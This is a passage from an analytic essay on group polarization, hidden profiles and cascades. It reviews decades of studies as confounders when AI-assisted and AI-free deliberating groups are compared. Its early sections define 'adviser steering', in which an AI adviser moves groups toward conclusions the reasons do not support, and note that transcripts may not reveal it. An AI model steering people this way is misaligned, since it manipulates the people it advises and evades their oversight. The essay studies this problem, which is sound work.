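# Group polarization and other group errors as an explanation of gaps between AI-assisted and AI-free deliberation

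## Why compare groups that have AI advisers with groups that have none?

Group polarization is the tendency of people who already lean one way on a question to lean further that way after discussing it together. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, along with other ways discussion can lead a group astray, such as when nobody mentions a decisive fact or everyone follows the first speaker. AI systems now take part in human deliberation as sources of information, questioners, moderators and writers of summaries. People who worry about the influence of these systems can look for it by having similar groups consider the same question without AI and comparing the conclusions. If the conclusions differ, the AI may have led the assisted groups astray. But the groups without AI may have gone astray on their own, through polarization or a similar error, in which case it would be a mistake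 to attribute the difference to the AI.

### The long reflection

The long reflection would depend on such a check more than most proposals. It is the idea that humanity should think slowly and carefully about its largest moral questions before it does anything irreversible on a cosmic scale. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make the world safe from catastrophes that would end its prospects, then take time to work out which future would be best. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay that quotes Ord's passage, argues from past mistakes. Past societies that thought themselves free of grave moral error were wrong, and if people had settled other stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Moral theories also differ enough that one theory's ideal future can be bad according to another, so a civilisation that acts on the wrong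 theory could lose most of what it might have achieved.

EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an entry in the effective altruism community's wiki, collects early estimates of how long this would take: Ord wrote of centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and William MacAskill, the other philosopher most associated with the idea, of perhaps a million. It also records an objection from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson that making the world safe would itself require the large, irreversible decisions, on matters such as global governance and space settlement, that the reflection was meant to prepare for. If they are right, there will be no quiet period for reflection first, and people will have to deliberate in stretches, under pressure from events.

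MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, he describes a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Among the conditions that might help, he lists collective deliberation structured so that better arguments win out over time. Group errors matter to the whole project because each can lead a group to reject the better argument.

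Expectations for the length of the long reflection have shortened sharply because of AI. Stefan Torges, in Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), contrasts the 10,000 years that MacAskill floated in 2018 with his own impression that thinkers in the field now take weeks or months seriously. The reasoning is that if AI compresses a century of intellectual progress into a decade, it compresses reflection too. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests the process might take thousands of years if human decision-makers insist on going through all of it themselves and won't defer to AI advisers, but perhaps only months if they will. It also suggests that a short process could be extended. The leading country could pause frontier AI development for a month, or convene a one-month global constitutional convention, and the participants could give themselves longer at the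 end. An AI adviser that biased the first month's discussion could then also bias the decision on whether to hold a second.

### What AI advisers offer, and the worry about them

The case for including AI systems in deliberation is mostly about quantity and speed. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted reflection might at some point make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. A reader who replied to the essay doubted this forecast, arguing that current systems combine existing ideas well but do little original thinking.

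Torges thinks AI can greatly speed up learning, which means coming to more accurate beliefs where there is a fact of the matter. He sees no shortcut for becoming, which means changing what one values and how one decides, because being told "if you reflected more, you would value X" does not make anyone value X. Predicting what someone will choose does not help either, because a prediction that stays true after they hear it either reports what they would have done anyway or causes them to do it. He thinks AI can still act as a mentor, coach or friend, but that people will have to learn to tell when such influence serves them and when it undermines them. By contrast, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that change their priorities in response to moral argument, once those systems are aligned, coherent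 and well-tested.

An adviser's role lies between a coach's and a decision-maker's, and advisers are a concern even if no one has bad intentions. An adviser chooses which considerations to raise, in what order and in what words. It may put people in situations that their values never had to handle. If many groups consult the same system, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it seems. Reading the transcripts may not reveal much, because when an adviser picks the message most likely to persuade out of a thousand possible ones, a reader probably needs comparable skill to see what the message will do.

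*Adviser steering* occurs when an AI adviser moves a group's conclusion towards a position that the available reasons and evidence do not support. An adviser that changes a group's mind by presenting a decisive fact has influenced the group without steering it. Even an adviser with the best intentions steers if it persuades people of something for which they have no good grounds.

### The AI-free group and the tempting inference

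The safeguard avoids the difficulty of judging the adviser's messages one by one. Organisers draw members from the same population, give every group the same question and briefing, and let some groups work with an AI system and others without. An *AI-free group* deliberates with no AI system and serves as the standard of comparison. An *AI-assisted group* is a comparable group that uses an AI system to inform or question its members, or to moderate or summarise their discussion. The *gap* is the difference between the conclusions that the two kinds of group reach on the same question.

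If researchers assign people at random to groups with and without AI advisers, and there are enough groups, the average gap between the groups' conclusions estimates the difference that the AI makes, as in a drug trial. The gap doesn't show whether the AI distorted the result, though it is easy to mistake it for a measure of steering. Doctors know before a trial starts that recovery is better than illness, so they can tell which arm did better. Nobody knows whether humanity should settle other stars, and it is easy to treat the AI-free groups' conclusion as the correct answer.

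In an invented example, two groups of six people, one with AI advisers and one without, discuss whether the first settlement ships should leave within a generation. Before they talk, each member privately marks a position from 1 (certainly not) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (certainly). The marks in both groups are 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, an average of 5. When the members mark their positions again after the discussion, the AI-free group averages 6, while the AI-assisted group still averages 5.

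A group's *shift* is the change in its average private position from before deliberation to after it. Here the AI-free group has a shift of one point and the assisted group a shift of zero, so the gap is one point. Only the group without an adviser moved, and at least three explanations fit these numbers. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the adviser held its group back by one point.

Perhaps the AI-free members heard the same two arguments for leaving from five different people and took the repetition for extra support, while the adviser reminded its group that nobody can recall a ship once it has gone. In that case, the AI-free group drifted and the adviser prevented a drift. Or perhaps one AI-free member knew a strong reason for leaving early and the others rightly gave it weight, while the adviser kept returning to the dangers and its group never considered that reason. That would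 be steering, even though the assisted group's average never moved, because the adviser kept the group from the conclusion its reasons supported. Or perhaps neither explanation is right, and another twelve people would have produced the opposite result, since groups set up in the same way end in different places. This spread is called *between-group variation*, and comparing a single pair of groups cannot rule it out as the explanation.

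If chance does not explain the gap, the verdict depends on the position that the available reasons support, which is a number the data do not include.

| Position the reasons support | AI-free group (ended at 6) | AI-assisted group (ended at 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | correct | 1 point too low |
| 5 | 1 point too high | correct |
| 4 | 2 points too high | 1 point too high |

The gap is one point in every row, but the adviser may have done harm in the first, done good in the second, and halved an error in the third.

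Both groups started at the same place, so the gap between them is the difference between their shifts, and a fault in either shift affects it. (If they had started half a point apart, the gap would include that half point too.) A gap of zero doesn't rule out faults. If the AI-free group drifts from 5 to 6 through its own dynamics and the adviser persuades the other group to move from 5 to 6 on bad grounds, the comparison shows no difference.

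Leaving out the AI adviser removes one outside influence on a group and leaves the others in place. This weakens one defense of the AI-free group as the right standard, which is that its conclusion, mistakes included, belongs to the people who reached it. On moral questions, that authorship may matter more than accuracy. Torges's argument about becoming gives this defense some force, since he holds that people must decide for themselves. But he also holds that no single procedure for reflection is privileged, and a discussion among six people without AI is one procedure among many. If the group's conclusion depended on who happened to speak first, or would have changed had a shy member mentioned what she knew, its members authored it only in a weak sense.

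### Two distinctions that prevent confusion

In group polarization, a group shifts further in the direction it already leaned, and its members may well end up closer to one another than they began. It is easily confused with political polarization, which usually means two camps moving apart. The six AI-free members above leaned towards sending the ships, since their starting average of 5 was above the midpoint of 4, and they moved to an average of 6. Suppose instead that they had ended at 3, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 7. The average would still be 5, so the group would not have polarized, although its members would disagree far more than before. A researcher has to record both the average and the level of disagreement to be sure of catching both kinds of change. A group that leans towards caution and grows more cautious has polarized just as much as one that leans towards risk and grows bolder.

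Advice differs from *facilitation*, which is help with the process of discussion (taking turns, prompting, summarising) that adds no opinion on the question. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested help close to this kind in an experiment with 391 small-group deliberations. Some participants first talked with a chatbot instructed to structure their reflection without directing it. Their groups then scored higher on the Discourse Quality Index, a measure of how well people deliberate, than groups with no prior reflection (by 0.31 standard deviations) and groups whose members had reflected unaided (by 0.27). The benefit was largest where members disagreed. These gains are modest and concern the quality of the discussion. But better discussion may lead to a different conclusion, so a chatbot that offers no opinion could still open a gap between assisted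 and unassisted groups without steering anyone.

Facilitation is harder to separate from advice when an AI writes summaries. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, which uses members' written opinions to draft many candidate statements of common ground. It then predicts how each member would rank them and runs a simulated election to pick a winner, which members criticise and the system revises. The machine isn't asked for its own view, and groups ended less divided than they began. Its first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements tended to give the minority more than its proportional share. Whether this is a flaw or a welcome protection for dissenters is debatable, but it shows that a system can tilt the text a group reads without advising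 the group on anything. A study's description of its AI as "facilitation" therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI had no influence on the substance.

### Three faults of AI-free groups

The AI-free group needs as much scrutiny as the AI adviser, starting with how its organisers recruit it. People who volunteer to deliberate without AI may share an outlook. A group is an *enclave* if its members talk among themselves and either lean the same way on the question or share a social position. Three faults in the AI-free group can produce a gap even when the adviser works properly.

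The first is group polarization, in which a group that leans one way moves further that way, sometimes beyond anything its reasons support.

Another group error is neglecting facts that only one or two members know, which can lead a group to choose badly even though its members together know enough to choose well.

The last is the *cascade*, in which people follow earlier judgements and so stop revealing what they know. Two or three early speakers can then settle the conclusion for everybody.

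## Why do like-minded groups become more extreme when they talk?

### From the risky shift to group polarization

Psychologists discovered group polarization by accident, and for most of a decade they mistook it for a narrower effect. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT's School of Industrial Management, wrote *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. His participants advised an imaginary person who had to choose between a safe option with a moderately good outcome and a risky one with a very good outcome. In one such dilemma, an engineer with a secure job has an offer from a new company that may fail. Participants were considerably more willing to recommend the risk after discussing a case than before, although people generally thought of committees as cautious. Psychologists called this the risky shift.

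Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem followed it up a year later in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*. Their participants read 12 everyday dilemmas and named the lowest chance of success, such as 3 in 10, at which they would still recommend the risky option. Groups accepted lower odds, and so more risk, than their members had alone. The members then answered again in private, because a group can push its members into a public compromise that none of them believes in. Their private answers had moved as much as the group decisions had, and the change was still there two to six weeks later. People who had no discussion did not shift.

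Belovicz and Finch (1971) pointed out in *A Critical Analysis of the "Risky Shift" Phenomenon* that nearly all of this evidence came from one questionnaire. By then, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had already studied questions unrelated to risk. In 1969 they asked French students to discuss statements about President de Gaulle, whom the students generally liked, and about Americans, whom they mostly didn't. After the discussions, the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. In 1972, David Myers and a colleague showed that groups discussing dilemmas can shift toward caution as well as risk, depending on which way the participants lean at the start. The risky shift was group polarization on questions where most people already favoured the risk.

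Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) report in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* that, by the mid-1990s, more than 200 laboratory and field studies supported the finding that groups become more extreme through discussion. This holds, they write, when all the members start out leaning the same way. Drawing on the literature, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) writes in *Deliberative Trouble?* that groups that start further from the middle are more likely to shift and tend to shift further. He adds that extreme movement is even more likely when like-minded people meet regularly and hear few competing views.

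In *Group-Induced Extremization* (1973), Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude collected the first ten published studies of discussion and extremity. They could give averages for the size of the effect in several of them, including Willem Doise's study of students rating their own school, Colin Fraser, Celia Gouge and Michael Billig's work on dilemmas, and Myers and George Bishop's study of racial attitudes.

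| Study | What the groups discussed | Scale | Before | After | Size of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) | De Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) | Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 0.48 |
| Doise (1969) | Their own school | −3 to +3 | −0.34 | −0.60 | 0.26 |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig (1971) | Dilemmas where most favoured risk | 1 to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 | 0.75 |
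| Fraser, Gouge and Billig (1971) | Dilemmas where most favoured caution | 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 | 0.18 |
| Myers and Bishop (1970) | Race relations, prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 | 1.91 |
| Myers and Bishop (1970) | Race relations, unprejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

Every move is away from the middle, but on the seven-point scales none reaches a full point, and the move on cautious dilemmas was too small for Fraser and his colleagues to distinguish from chance. The AI-free group in the example of the settlement ships moved from 5 to 6, more than any of these averages. Polarization of ordinary size would therefore account for part of that gap and leave the rest to something else. (These are averages over many groups, though, and a single group can move a good deal further.)

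In most of these studies, the "after" figure is a position the group had to agree on unanimously. This is weaker evidence than private answers, but three of the research teams also asked members for their private views after the group had agreed, and the shift remained. Myers and Bishop didn't require agreement. Their prejudiced and unprejudiced groups began about 4 points apart and ended about 6.4 points apart.

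### A lopsided pool of arguments

In the leading explanation, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, each person knows a sample of the existing arguments on a question, and that sample determines their initial opinion. In discussion people hear arguments they didn't know, and if most of the existing arguments favor one side, most of the new ones they hear will too.

Suppose eight arguments exist for a policy and four against it, all equally strong. Each of six members knows two arguments for and one against, a net score of +1, and together they know all twelve. Once they have shared everything, every member knows eight for and four against, a net score of +4. All six now favour the policy more strongly than any of them did at the start, though nobody has misled anyone or given in to pressure.

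But two against one is the same ratio as eight against four, so the example only produces a shift if people respond to the number of arguments as well as the balance. Someone who averaged the arguments would not shift. Verlin Hinsz and James Davis tested this in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984) by varying how many arguments people received and how persuasive the arguments were, and found that both made a difference. They concluded that the version of the theory in which people take a weighted average of arguments is incomplete because it doesn't account for the effect of number.

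Real discussions tend to be more lopsided than this one, because people mostly voice arguments that favour the view they already hold. Lamm and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment by Myers and Bishop in which 76% of the arguments favoured the side dominant at the start. If twelve arguments split that way, about nine would be for and three against, a net score of +6.

Repetition can have a similar effect. In the example, the six members hold twelve favourable and six unfavourable arguments, counting duplicates. A listener who counted each mention as a new argument would also arrive at +6, although the stock of distinct arguments supports only +4. Moving from +1 to +4 looks like learning and moving from +4 to +6 looks like a mistake, but a before-and-after questionnaire records both as the same kind of shift.

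Some of the evidence for this account is fairly direct. Burnstein and Vinokur gave people new arguments without telling them other members' positions, and their attitudes still polarized. Bishop and Myers found in 1974 that the number of arguments in a discussion, and the side they favoured, predicted the size of the shift well. If the account is right, a group should shift little on a question its members have already discussed thoroughly, and a lot on one where each member knows a few arguments the others don't. Questions about the far future look more like the second kind.

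### Comparison with other members

According to the social comparison account, most people also want to be a little better than average by their group's own standards, and they adjust their positions when they learn where the average is.

Suppose a member of the settlement group marked 5 and thinks of herself as somewhat bolder than most people. She assumes that the others are around 4. When she learns that their average is 5, she sees that she is typical. To be a point bolder than the others, as she had assumed she was, she has to move to 6. If all six members move up a point for the same reason, the group's average rises from 5 to 6 without anyone having heard a new argument.

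Two 1970s experiments cited by Brauer and colleagues isolated this process by showing people the average or the spread of other people's answers without any discussion. This alone produced polarization. An AI facilitator that opened a meeting with a tally of members' views might therefore cause a shift, as might a human chair who asked for a show of hands.

Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that people move because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments make the move easier by giving them reasons for it. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone explain the findings adequately. The dispute is hard to settle from ordinary discussions, because learning someone's position often lets you guess their arguments, and hearing their arguments reveals their position.

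Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, which pooled 33 effects from 21 articles, is the usual reference for how the dispute came out. The average correlation with polarization was about 0.44 for social comparison and about 0.75 for persuasive arguments. Isenberg concluded that both processes operate, with arguments having the stronger effect. The experiments were designed to bring out one process or the other, so they are evidence that each can polarize people, but they don't measure how much each contributes in an ordinary meeting.

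### Restating one's own view

Both of those accounts concern what people hear from others. Markus Brauer, Charles Judd and Melissa Gliner suspected that people's own talking also contributes to polarization. In earlier research, two of them had found that people who state an attitude more often come to hold it more strongly. They proposed that each statement focuses a person on the features that fit their overall view, and the person gradually stops considering the features that don't.

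People both speak and listen in a normal discussion, which makes the effects of each hard to separate, so the researchers controlled how much each person did of both. They formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as national health care or cuts in military spending. Instead of holding an open discussion, the students met in pairs for 15 one-minute exchanges. Each had 30 seconds to give a view on an issue printed on a slip of paper while the other listened without replying. A fixed schedule set how often each student spoke about an issue (zero to six times) and heard about it (zero to five times), so that the two were almost unrelated.

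Afterwards the students rated their attitudes on a 29-point scale, where the most extreme answers are 14 points from the middle. After adjustment for their starting positions, their answers averaged 5.81 points from the middle on issues they had discussed and 4.84 on issues they hadn't. Each additional time a student had stated a view added about 0.09 points to that distance. Hearing a view one more time added 0.05, which was not reliably different from zero. Hearing from one more person added 0.21, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

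By linear extrapolation, a student who spoke six times would have moved about half a point through speaking alone, and one who heard from three different people would have moved slightly more. Neither effect is negligible, since the difference between discussed and undiscussed issues was only about a point. The undiscussed issues are a reasonable control, but the researchers used a nine-point scale beforehand and a 29-point scale afterwards, so they could not directly measure how far anyone had moved.

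The researchers also transcribed the statements in 16 of the groups, eight where speaking had the largest effect and eight where it had the smallest. Speaking polarized people most in groups whose members adopted one another's arguments. The correlation was 0.62, and it remained at 0.54 after controlling for the quality of the arguments. Because the sample was small and people may repeat good arguments for reasons that the quality ratings missed, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told some groups to use each other's arguments and told others not to. Speaking had a stronger effect in the groups that reused arguments.

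This is relevant to AI systems that are only supposed to facilitate. A chatbot that interviews members one at a time has each of them state their view repeatedly, and a system that writes summaries restates their arguments to them in new words. Brauer's students only talked to each other, so it's a guess that machines would have the same effect. If they do, an assisted group could polarize more than an AI-free group.

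### Group identity

Sunstein reports that groups with a salient shared identity, such as Republicans or lawyers, shift more than groups without one, such as jurors. In the 1980s, John Turner and his colleagues proposed that discussion makes people aware of themselves as members of a group, and that they then move towards what they think a typical member believes. The view they imagine is usually more extreme than the group's actual average, because people define a typical member partly by contrast with outsiders. For example, Democrats who are thinking about Republicans will picture a typical Democrat as well to the left of the average one.

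The early experimental evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on arguments. Doise had some of his students think about a rival school by estimating what its students thought of them. Their groups became more extreme than the other groups, but only just (p < 0.06 on a one-tailed test, a lenient standard). The difference disappeared when members gave their own views afterwards. Lamm and colleagues also point out that the students who had thought about the rivals were probably somewhat more extreme before the discussion.

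Identity could still matter for a comparison with AI-assisted groups. If the question under discussion concerns AI, organisers who tell a group that it is the one deliberating without AI may give it an identity it didn't have before.

### A minority that joins the majority

A group's average can become more extreme even if none of its members does. Lamm and her colleagues illustrate this with four people on a scale from −5 to +5:

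| | A | B | C | D | Average position | Average distance from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +5 | +2 | +1 | −2 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| After | +5 | +2 | +1 | 0 | +2.0 | 2.0 |

Only D has moved, from mild opposition to neutrality. This shifts the group's average further from the middle, so the group has polarized, even though its members are on average closer to the middle than before. Lamm and colleagues thought that much of the early evidence might reflect this kind of shift. When most members lean one way, a dissenter hears more arguments for the majority's side than for her own and may also feel pressure to agree, particularly if the group has to reach a unanimous position.

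Kogan and Wallach's 1966 data fit this well. They found that discussion did not make individuals more extreme, and if anything made them less so. Doise later reanalysed the same data and found that the *groups'* positions had become more extreme. A 1970 study by Clark McCauley produced both results.

But dissenters moving toward the majority can't be the whole explanation. Myers and Bishop found in 1971 that individuals did become more extreme on questions where most people already leaned clearly to one side. Brauer and his colleagues probably provide better evidence, because they formed groups in which nobody was on the opposite side of the five issues, although a few members may have been neutral. Members of these groups still became more extreme on the issues they discussed.

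A group's decision rule can have a similar effect. If three members of a five-person committee favour a policy and two oppose it, a majority vote turns 60% support into a decision for the policy without anyone changing their mind. Some psychologists therefore use *choice shift* for the difference between a group's decision and its members' earlier views, and reserve *group polarization* for changes in the members' private positions. Hinsz and Davis's results supported this distinction. Researchers comparing AI-free and AI-assisted groups should decide beforehand which of these to measure, and measure the same thing in both.

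### Two larger experiments

Most of the research so far used students and short exchanges. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tried something closer to a citizens' meeting. They sorted 63 people from two Colorado cities into ten groups, mostly of six. The five groups from Boulder were liberal and the five from Colorado Springs were conservative, and the researchers checked that participants fitted their city's political reputation. The groups discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Each person rated these proposals anonymously on a ten-point scale before and after the discussion.

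The liberal groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservative groups became more conservative. The largest change was on the treaty, where people in Colorado Springs moved from about 5, near the middle of the scale, to about 3. People in Boulder were already close to the top on the treaty and civil unions, so they had little room to move, and they shifted by about half a point or less on each issue. The two cities ended up further apart, and people within each group disagreed less.

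In Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, Sunstein and Hastie write that they believe the experiment accurately reflects much real-world deliberation. Participants rated the proposals anonymously, which rules out the possibility that they merely went along in public. But members of the same group influence each other, so the study has only ten independent observations, from two cities in one state. It also had no participants who rated the proposals twice without a discussion in between, and no politically mixed groups. The lack of a no-discussion comparison is less worrying, because people who answered twice without talking in several of the early experiments did not shift. The lack of mixed groups matters more, because it means the study can't separate the effect of talking to like-minded people from the effect of talking.

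Schkade, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had run a much larger experiment on juries a few years earlier. About 3,000 people eligible for jury service formed over 500 mock juries of six. They considered personal injury cases and decided how to punish the company responsible. Each juror recorded a private judgement before the jury deliberated towards a unanimous verdict. Some juries rated how severe the punishment should be on a scale from 0 to 8, while others set punitive damages in dollars.

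Juries showed the usual polarization on the rating scale. Those whose members started in the upper half tended to reach harsher verdicts than their median member had favoured, and those that started in the lower half tended to reach more lenient ones. Dollar awards, however, rose almost regardless of where the jury began, which the researchers called the *severity shift*.

Averaging might explain part of the shift. Sunstein gives the example of a jury whose members' preferred awards have a median of $1 million and an average of $1.5 million, as they would if six members favoured $0.2, $0.5, $1, $1, $2 and $4.3 million. If the jury awarded the average, it would give 50% more than the median member wanted, without anyone having become more severe. But an average can never exceed the highest figure in it, and can equal it only if everyone agrees. In 27% of the mock juries, the award was at least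 as high as the highest that any member had favoured beforehand, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. Sunstein and Hastie take it that people who are inclined to punish become more punitive together. Another possibility is that once a jury has decided that the company behaved badly, it is generally easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one.

The experiment used over 500 juries, so chance is not a plausible explanation for any of these results. However, it had no group of jurors who reconsidered the case alone, and no company had to pay the awards. It also compared private judgements with a verdict that had to be unanimous, so the main result is a choice shift, which is less informative about whether each juror privately came to want a larger award.

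Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In the United States, federal appeals judges usually sit in panels of three. According to Sunstein and Hastie, the party of the presidents who appointed the other two judges often predicts a judge's vote better than the party of the president who appointed that judge. Sunstein also mentions several mock jury studies that were not designed to test for polarization. Polarization appeared in every case where the published data allowed a check.

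### When the members disagree

All of these results come from groups that mostly leaned one way. The arguments account and the comparison account make the same prediction for such groups, which is one reason the dispute between them lasted so long. Their predictions differ when a group consists of two camps of similar size.

Suppose that three members each know two arguments for a policy and one against, while three others each know one for and two against. The first three have a net score of +1 and the others −1. If the group's arguments are balanced overall, everyone who hears them all ends at 0, so the two camps converge. But if members mainly want to be good representatives of their own camp, the opposing camp's presence should push the two further apart.

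In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Vinokur and Burnstein created groups of this kind in two experiments with 455 undergraduates. The two camps moved much closer together. The groups also polarized, with the overall average moving further in the direction it had leaned at the start, but this shift was small by comparison.

A group's average view can become more extreme even as its members move closer together. For example, six people might start at 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale with its midpoint at 4, and finish at 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Their average moves from about 4.2 to 4.5, slightly further in the direction they already leaned, while the gap between the two camps' averages falls from more than four points to one.

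Vinokur and Burnstein also found that the camps converged less on more popular topics. The arguments account predicts this, because people who already know the other side's best points learn less from meeting it. So the convergence may not extend to subjects people have argued about all their lives, where the camps may have no new arguments to exchange. Undergraduates in a laboratory also have less at stake than, for example, delegates to a constitutional convention.

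With that reservation, the experiments suggest that recruitment matters a great deal. An AI-free group of like-minded people will probably become more extreme, while one that contains two camps will probably become more moderate. Sunstein accepts that mixing is not the only factor. He notes that James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, which bring together varied participants and give them briefing materials, do not systematically polarize, and he attributes this to the setting.

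### How well the finding holds up

Most of the 200-odd studies date from before researchers commonly registered their hypotheses in advance, many were small, and journals have tended to prefer positive results. The effect sizes from that period, including the correlations that Isenberg pooled, are therefore probably somewhat too high. The direction of the effect is much less likely to be wrong, because it appeared with different questions, scales and countries, and in studies designed to test something else.

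Jessica Keating, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd reported in 2016 that people became more extreme after political discussions with others who shared their views. The participants also underestimated how much they had changed, partly because they remembered their earlier attitudes as more extreme than they had been. So in AI-free groups, asking members whether the discussion influenced them is no substitute for recording their positions beforehand.

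Like-minded groups don't always become more extreme. In 2019 Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola had groups made up entirely of Democrats or entirely of Republicans estimate numbers on politically charged questions of fact. Participants didn't talk, but they could see their peers' average estimate and revise their own. Their estimates became more accurate, and the difference between the parties got smaller. The lack of conversation alone doesn't explain this, because experiments in the 1970s polarized people by showing them only the group's average. The obvious difference is that those participants were giving opinions, whereas Becker's were estimating quantities with a right answer, where there is little to gain from being bolder than the people around you. A question such as whether to send the ships involves both opinion and fact, so an AI-free group could easily become more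 accurate about the facts while becoming more extreme about what to do.

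## Why do groups overlook what only a few members know?

In the arguments account of polarization, discussion makes people more extreme because it brings out points that only one of them knew, and most of those points favour the side the group already prefers. But sometimes they favour the other side, and the group would change its mind if everyone heard them and weighed them properly. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, a situation in which the best option becomes clear only when members pool facts that each holds alone.

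Suppose three people have to choose between options A and B. A has six merits and B has three, all equally important. Everyone knows all three of B's merits, but each person knows only two of A's, and no two people know the same one.

| | Known merits of A | Known merits of B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Member 2 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Member 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
| All three together | 6 | 3 | A |

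Each member arrives preferring B, which is reasonable given what he or she knows. They could agree on B within a minute and never find out that together they had the facts to choose better.

### Why shared facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, treat a discussion as a sample of what the members know and expect it to be biased in two ways. Members tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, partly because others expect them to argue for it. A fact that several members know is also more likely to come up, because only one of them has to remember it and say it.

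Stasser's formula for this second bias assumes that each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* people know the fact, the chance that all of them leave it out is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.3, the chance is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 for a fact that all three members know and 0.3 for a fact that only one member knows. The group can then expect to hear about 3 × 0.657 ≈ 2.0 merits of B and 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 merits of A, so slightly more of the discussion favours B even though A has twice as many merits.

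Adding people who know only the shared facts makes this worse. If six people know B's merits, each merit comes up with probability 0.88, while a fact known to one person stays at 0.3. More thorough discussion helps because it raises *p*. In the three-person example, the group can expect to hear more merits of A than of B once *p* exceeds about 0.38. At 0.5, the expected numbers are 3.0 for A and 2.6 for B.

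However, a careful listener would do better than these totals suggest. She already knows B's three merits, so she learns nothing from hearing them again. She also knows two of A's merits and can expect to hear 1.2 of the other four, for an average of 3.2 for A against 3 for B. With *p* at 0.3, she would end up preferring A about 35% of the time, be undecided 41% of the time, and still prefer B only 24% of the time. So if people kept an accurate count, even a rather poor discussion would weaken the group's support for B. In experiments, that support often grows, so failing to mention facts can't be the whole explanation.

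### How often groups find the better option

Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose between three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In 18 groups, every student read the full descriptions. In the other 38, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, though together the four had the full descriptions. The researchers warned all the students that others in their group might know things they didn't.

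Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 other groups. In 21 of those 38, the researchers had distributed the facts so that most students would start out preferring B. The share of students in these 21 groups who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. This is ordinary polarization, but here we can call the shift a mistake because the researchers wrote the candidates' descriptions and knew what the students were missing.

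In the remaining 17 groups, the researchers split the early support between B and C, hoping that disagreement would bring out more facts. It didn't, and these groups chose A no more often than the other partly informed groups. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, among others, have since had more success with disagreement, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. The seven partly informed groups that chose A all happened to include at least two members who favoured him from the start. Of the 31 groups in the whole experiment that began with majority or unanimous support for one candidate, 30 chose that candidate. So the fully informed groups may not have discussed the candidates any better. They also mostly confirmed their first impressions, which were right.

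In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). That figure may refer to odds rather than probabilities, because meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes usually compare odds. If 80% of fully informed groups succeed, the success rate for groups with a hidden profile would be 10% if the figure refers to probabilities, and about a third if it refers to odds. Either way, the effect is very large for this kind of research.

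But groups do not always fail. In Sharika and colleagues' own experiment, groups of three to six people chose between candidates for a university post, and 23 of the 44 groups they analysed chose the right one. The researchers had told participants that one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally. Perhaps people search harder when they know there is a right answer, but the experiment had no comparison groups without those instructions.

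*Zoom and its Discontents*, an article about how paediatric heart specialists make decisions by video call, cites a study in which clinical teams were significantly more likely to make a wrong diagnosis when the case contained a hidden profile. The article also reports that, in Lu, Yuan and McLeod's analysis, teams that communicated by computer pooled facts and made decisions as well as teams that met in person. Deliberating online therefore probably doesn't make an AI-free group more likely to overlook what only a few members know.

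An AI system could collect each member's notes and list every fact once. The assisted group might then choose A while the AI-free group chose B.

### Facts that members hear and discount

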